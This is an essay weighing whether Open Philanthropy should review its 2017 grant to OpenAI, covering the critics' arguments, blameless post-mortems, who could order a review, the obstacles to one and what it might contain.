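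Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, replied by quoting the 2017 grant page, which said that the case for the grant depended on the partnership. He pointed out that Open Philanthropy had been trying to buy influence over OpenAI's safety and governance, so showing that OpenAI was bad would not prove the grant was a bad one.

Fowler agreed that speeding up OpenAI had not been the purpose, and apologised for being ambiguous. His other reasons were that the influence had achieved little, since the board could not keep Altman out after dismissing him, and that the partnership had helped OpenAI look safer than it was and had led people to work there. He added that the money itself may have brought powerful AI closer. He roughly estimated that it could instead have funded an organisation the size of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety group, for about a decade at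 its 2017 budget, or saved about 1,300 children's lives.

Shlegeris thought this fell far short of showing that the grant was so obviously wrong when it was made that everyone involved should lose credibility. He noted that when the board dismissed Altman, prediction markets gave Altman a substantial chance of staying gone. If Altman had stayed gone, Fowler would probably not have called the board seat's effect underwhelming.

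Fowler accepted that his post was provocative and did not fully explain its premises, and he withdrew his complaint that Shlegeris had read him uharitably. He conceded that he might have misread the grant page's remarks on distributing AI broadly. The point about prediction markets changed his view only slightly, because he thought Open Philanthropy had known much more about OpenAI than the average forecaster did.

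Shlegeris had the stronger argument about how obvious the outcome was. If forecasters could not predict the result of the board's revolt in the week it happened, Karnofsky could hardly have predicted it in 2017. But Fowler's second premise doesn't depend on predicting that result, because anyone could have known in 2017 that great wealth makes promises harder to keep. One reader objected that OpenAI was a non-profit at the time. Fowler answered that a donor should be exceptionally careful with any group trying to build AGI, because success would give it exceptional reasons to break its commitments later. Open Philanthropy's records might show whether its staff considered this and what protection they thought a single board seat would give.

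Fowler's remedy goes much further than his evidence supports. Even a foreseeable mistake over one grant wouldn't show that the same people had judged everything else badly, and they were not all equally responsible. One reader who largely agreed with him thought Christiano, who had been only a technical adviser, was less to blame.

### Reviewing without blame

Another reader thought Fowler was looking for scapegoats and proposed an inquiry like the reports Google's software engineers write after a serious failure. The engineers assume that everyone meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had, and they look for causes and ways to change the system without accusing anyone. Google's guidance traces the practice to medicine and aviation, where people who fear punishment may hide mistakes that later kill someone. The reader argued that a detailed investigation would need the cooperation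 of the people who made the OpenAI grant, and that they would be less likely to help if critics had already decided to remove them.

Someone else asked who Karnofsky and Christiano were accountable to. A manager at Google can ask for a blame-free report because the engineers work for the company and have to take part. Nobody on LessWrong had that power over Open Philanthropy. The reader who had proposed the blame-free approach conceded that this difference mattered, and said a demand for an investigation or an apology would have been easier to support.

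The objection is strong. Aviation investigators may be gentle about blame, but the American agency that investigates air accidents can compel witnesses to testify. A philanthropic review that promised not to blame anyone, without that power, would get only what people chose to offer. It would also have trouble with cases where one person's judgement really was the cause. One participant warned that strict rules against scapegoating destroy information that others need to judge whose advice to trust.

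Several readers worried that forcing people out after a failed bet would discourage their successors from making bets. Outsiders notice grants that go wrong but rarely notice good grants that nobody made, so a cautious leader can look wise while missing most opportunities. One reader suggested treating a donor who wasted money on a long shot differently from one who funded something with a clear and foreseeable risk of serious harm. The OpenAI grant is hard to place between these two cases without knowing what staff expected.

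Another suggestion was to judge leaders by how they treated people who disagreed with them at the time. A leader who called the grant a close decision and heard the objections has less to answer for than one who used their influence to silence critics. This test would be fair, and it would be reasonably practical because old emails and meeting notes should show who objected and what reply they got. It would also guard against hindsight bias, since it is harder to call the mistake obvious if hardly anyone objected in 2017.

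### Who has the authority

Open Philanthropy gets most of its money from Moskovitz and his wife, so it would find it very hard to refuse them a review, even though Moskovitz has described his formal power over it as limited. In a 2024 forum discussion about Good Ventures, he wrote that his vote on the board was not a controlling one, and that his apparent power came from the lack of other funders. He said he would happily leave the board, or enlarge it so that his vote counted for less.

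For years, Good Ventures mostly left the judgement of grants to Open Philanthropy's staff. A commenter in *lukeprog's Quick takes*, a thread Muehlhauser started under his username, said Good Ventures had almost never rejected a grant that Open Philanthropy referred to it. That changed in 2024, when Good Ventures withdrew from several smaller areas that made up less than 5% of its annual giving.

Moskovitz's explanation shows that he, the main donor, had examined the results of past grants, lost some confidence in the process and changed what he would pay for. He wrote that he had disagreed with specific outcomes too often to trust by default. He had tried to deal with the problem grant by grant, but could not connect his first impressions closely enough with how the grants turned out, and he did not sufficiently trust Open Philanthropy's judgement either. His examples concerned public reputation,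 demands on his attention and causes he wasn't convinced by, such as insect welfare. He did not mention acceleration, but he could still ask for the same scrutiny of the AI grants.

The board could also order a review, but Tuna, Moskovitz and Karnofsky were all closely involved with the funder when it made the OpenAI grant. Tuna chairs the board, Moskovitz was a member when he wrote those comments, and Karnofsky remained on it when he left his job in 2024. The three could step aside and let other directors choose an investigator, or the board could accept Moskovitz's offer to enlarge it and give the task to the new members. Berger could also commission the review himself, and his background in global health makes him well placed to do so.

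Other donors also have some leverage, because they could make a published review a condition of giving. But donors who made their money at AI companies might not be eager to ask whether philanthropy had helped such companies grow.

Regulators are unlikely to require a fuller review. American tax authorities and state attorneys general look at whether a charity's money served charitable purposes and whether insiders enriched themselves. They would find little to pursue in a disclosed grant to a registered non-profit, even an unwise one. The courts have forced OpenAI's founders and directors to testify, but only because Musk had legal claims against the company. Fowler and other critics have no comparable claim against Open Philanthropy.

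The public can ask for a fuller review but can't require one. In early 2024 Berger wrote that some decisions would now reflect more input from Moskovitz and Tuna, and a reader asked him for concrete examples. Three months later the reader reported that there had been no answer. Outsiders have also tried to collect evidence themselves. In December 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about AI risk, published *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a critical account of what Open Philanthropy had believed about AI, and invited people to correct it. People can respond to such an appeal with what they remember, but it doesn't oblige anyone to release documents.

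Critics can at least appeal to the funder's stated values. In 2012, GiveWell said it shared with Good Ventures an interest in more transparency and accountability. That statement makes a flat refusal to review a grant harder to explain, though it doesn't promise a review of any particular grant.

### What would get in the way

Karnofsky may still owe OpenAI confidentiality for what he learned as a director. A reviewer would need OpenAI's permission to read board minutes, and OpenAI has little reason to help a funder decide whether the grant should have been made. But Open Philanthropy has its own emails, its internal assessment of the grant and its decision not to renew on file, so much of the review could go ahead without OpenAI, although staff might have to remove some passages.

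One person who answered Yudkowsky's appeal recalled a private talk in 2018 by roughly two people whom Open Philanthropy worked closely with or regarded as senior advisers. The speakers wanted to take seriously the possibility that powerful AI would arrive soon, but asked listeners to keep this confidential. They feared that speaking openly would persuade others to get involved in AI without persuading them that it was dangerous. If the memory is accurate, people close to the funder were worrying about a form of acceleration a year after the OpenAI grant. The account doesn't show what Open Philanthropy's staff thought. Nobody can check it because the person would not name the speakers, but a reviewer who could promise anonymity might get further.

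Karnofsky's personal ties would complicate the interviews, because he would be answering questions about a competitor of his employer and about advice his brother-in-law may have given. He might be fair, but readers would have to trust him unless documents from the time supported his account.

Grantees might also hold back. Muehlhauser's list showed that they could criticise AI companies, but they may be less willing to criticise their main funder. In the Good Ventures discussion, Oliver Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong, said that the withdrawals were discouraging people from pursuing unusual ideas. Moskovitz replied that he trusted Habryka's reading of how people felt, and accepted that his decisions had had "a chilling effect". He said he had not intended this and would try to reduce it.

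Habryka has suggested elsewhere that the OpenAI case may be one of the easier ones to discuss. He thought that Open Philanthropy no longer minded criticism of OpenAI after the attempt to dismiss Altman, because it had no relationship left to protect, but that criticising Anthropic was still slightly risky. He warned that he was speculating about other people's motives. In the same comment he guessed, with considerable doubt, that Redwood Research could no longer get Open Philanthropy's money. That guess was wrong by November 2025, when Redwood won its large grant.

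The donor's attitude may be the largest obstacle. Moskovitz wrote in 2024 that he would not explain specific decisions because "additional information is used as additional attack surface area". He later clarified that he meant attacks from effective altruists, who he thought used each explanation to start another argument. In an earlier exchange, he had asked a reader who wanted more details whether they would accept being told that there were good reasons to withhold them, or would then ask for the reasons. He also said that people often complain that nobody scrutinises Open Philanthropy while they are scrutinising it themselves. His frustration is understandable, since he spent hours answering critics in that discussion and got more questions in return. But these public arguments arise partly because people have only incomplete information to discuss.

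### Can a few mistakes outweigh many good grants?

Habryka also gave the strongest reason for concentrating on a few large decisions. He said he respected many people at Open Philanthropy and much of their work, but he thought that someone in its position could get many things right and a few wrong and still cause great harm overall. He believed this had happened and called the combined giving of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures "quite bad for the world", though he expected most readers to disagree.

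Suppose a funder makes 20 grants. Nineteen of them each reduce the chance of a catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, and one raises it by 0.25 points. The 19 good grants reduce the risk by a total of 0.19 points, so the funder raises the risk by 0.06 points overall, even though 95% of its grants were good. If the bad grant had added only 0.1 points, the funder would have lowered the risk by 0.09 points overall.

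Habryka gave no such numbers in the discussion. When a reader asked why he thought the giving was harmful rather than less good than it could be, another reader pointed to a comment he had made elsewhere. He therefore showed that a large mistake could outweigh everything else, but not that one did. He also had a stake in the dispute, because Open Philanthropy had stopped funding his organisation.

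The replies from the funder's side dealt mostly with the withdrawals. Berger apologised to the affected grantees for the surprise and said Good Ventures, not Open Philanthropy, had made the decision. Habryka said staff could no longer make a non-trivial share of their most valuable grants, and called this a huge shift. Berger accepted "non-trivial" but thought "huge" was a matter of judgement. Moskovitz told Habryka that he had never expected to live up to Habryka's values and was trying to get back to living by his own. Neither Berger nor Moskovitz answered the claim that the funder had done more harm than good, though Habryka had said his comment probably didn't need a response.

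In October 2025, Good Ventures partly reversed course. It became open again to funding research on whether AI systems could matter morally and to considering a wider range of right-of-centre work on AI policy.

Other people have answered the broader claim directly. One critic suggested that efforts to build a community concerned about AI risk had led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and so had probably done great harm on balance. A defender replied that anyone who blames those efforts for the companies must also credit them with the wider movement to prevent catastrophe, and doubted that the efforts had sped up AI enough to outweigh that benefit. A review could narrow this dispute by establishing how much of the blame or credit belongs to particular grants, but it could not settle it, because the dispute is about the history of a whole field.

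The podcast episode *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025) covered Habryka's criticisms, mainly his claim that Moskovitz's concern for his own reputation had restricted what staff could fund. The hosts acknowledged that the discussion was one-sided. They had invited Open Philanthropy to record its own episode, but it declined and sent a written response, which they read out at the end. A written reply is a reasonable way for a busy organisation to take part, though it doesn't allow follow-up questions.

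### What a feasible review would contain

A useful review could be small. It would start with records Open Philanthropy already has: the messages Moskovitz reread, the internal case for the grant, the portfolio review staff completed in its first year, any later check-ins, and whatever staff wrote when they decided not to renew. For Epoch, the reviewer would need the grant investigations and any agreement about who owned the benchmarks. For the moves to AI companies, the most useful record would be a list of who recused themselves from which decisions.

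The reviewer would then interview Karnofsky, Christiano, Dario Amodei, the staff member who investigated the OpenAI grant, and some of OpenAI's early recruits. Finding people who had advised against the grant would be just as important. For Epoch, interviewing Sevilla and the grant investigators would probably be enough.

The three follow-up questions from 2017 are an obvious starting point. The reviewer should add some that Open Philanthropy did not ask in public:

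- What did staff expect the money and the endorsement to do to the speed of AI development?
- Why did they prefer general support and a board seat to a grant for safety research alone?
- Who objected, and how did the decision-makers respond?
- What did Karnofsky try to change at OpenAI, and what happened?
- Did anyone try to secure a successor for the board seat? One reader of Fowler's post thought that $30 million for a seat might still have been a fair price, and that losing the seat was the real mistake.
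- What did staff know about the views of Epoch's researchers, and did the departures affect the later grants?
- Knowing only what they knew then, would they make the same decisions again?

A fuller review would need an independent reviewer. After FTX collapsed, *Should we audit Dustin Moskovitz* (2022) proposed that an independent investigator check whether Moskovitz's fortune was legitimate and stable. In the discussion that followed, one person suggested choosing an organisation that received little or none of its money from the people under scrutiny. Another wanted nobody from the effective altruism movement. A review of the OpenAI grant should follow a similar rule, and the reviewer should also own no shares in AI companies. A complete outsider might miss the significance of a remark about alignment research, so an experienced investigator could work with a technical specialist who meets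 the same conditions.

The reviewer could give the full findings to the directors who had no part in the decisions and publish a shorter version. In that version, the reviewer should quote the important documents where the law allows, explain what is missing and why, and let the people discussed add a reply. A bare summary, like the one OpenAI published after WilmerHale's investigation, would convince few people who weren't already convinced.

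### The case for leaving it alone

A review might cost about $300,000, or 1% of the OpenAI grant. This estimate uses invented but plausible figures: two reviewers working for six months at $200,000 a year each, plus $100,000 for lawyers. Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety work in 2026, so the review would pay for itself if it made a single year of that spending 0.03% more effective.

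Time is probably a better objection than money. The people who could answer the questions are busy, and Coefficient Giving believes it may have only a few years before AI transforms the world. Ten senior people giving 20 hours each would spend 200 hours, about five weeks of one person's work, on decisions nobody can undo. If that delayed one excellent grant at the wrong time, the loss could easily exceed the $300,000.

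The lessons might also be out of date. OpenAI no longer needs a philanthropist's money, and most of the people who shaped the 2017 decision have left the funder or stopped advising it. A finding that Karnofsky should have bargained harder for a lasting board seat would do little to help someone who now funds independent research groups. The questions about endorsement, conflicts of interest and acceleration are more current, because the funder still trains people who go to AI companies and has just renewed its support for Epoch.

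The legal problems could be worse than the cost. Musk has said he will appeal, and a frank report on OpenAI's early governance might interest lawyers on either side. Careful advisers might cut so much that critics dismissed the report as a whitewash, wasting the funder's time and goodwill. Staff might also write less honest notes if they expected outsiders to read them one day, which would make future decisions worse.

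A review could also reach the wrong conclusion. Blaming one bold grant for everything OpenAI later did could make staff too timid, and turning down a single good $10 million grant would do more damage than the review's whole budget could repair.

These arguments are good ones against a long investigation with a promise to publish everything, but weaker against a short account by Berger, like the one he wrote about Wytham Abbey, which would take very little time. If he found no answers in the organisation's own papers, that would be worth knowing too, and the directors could then decide whether to pay someone to look further.
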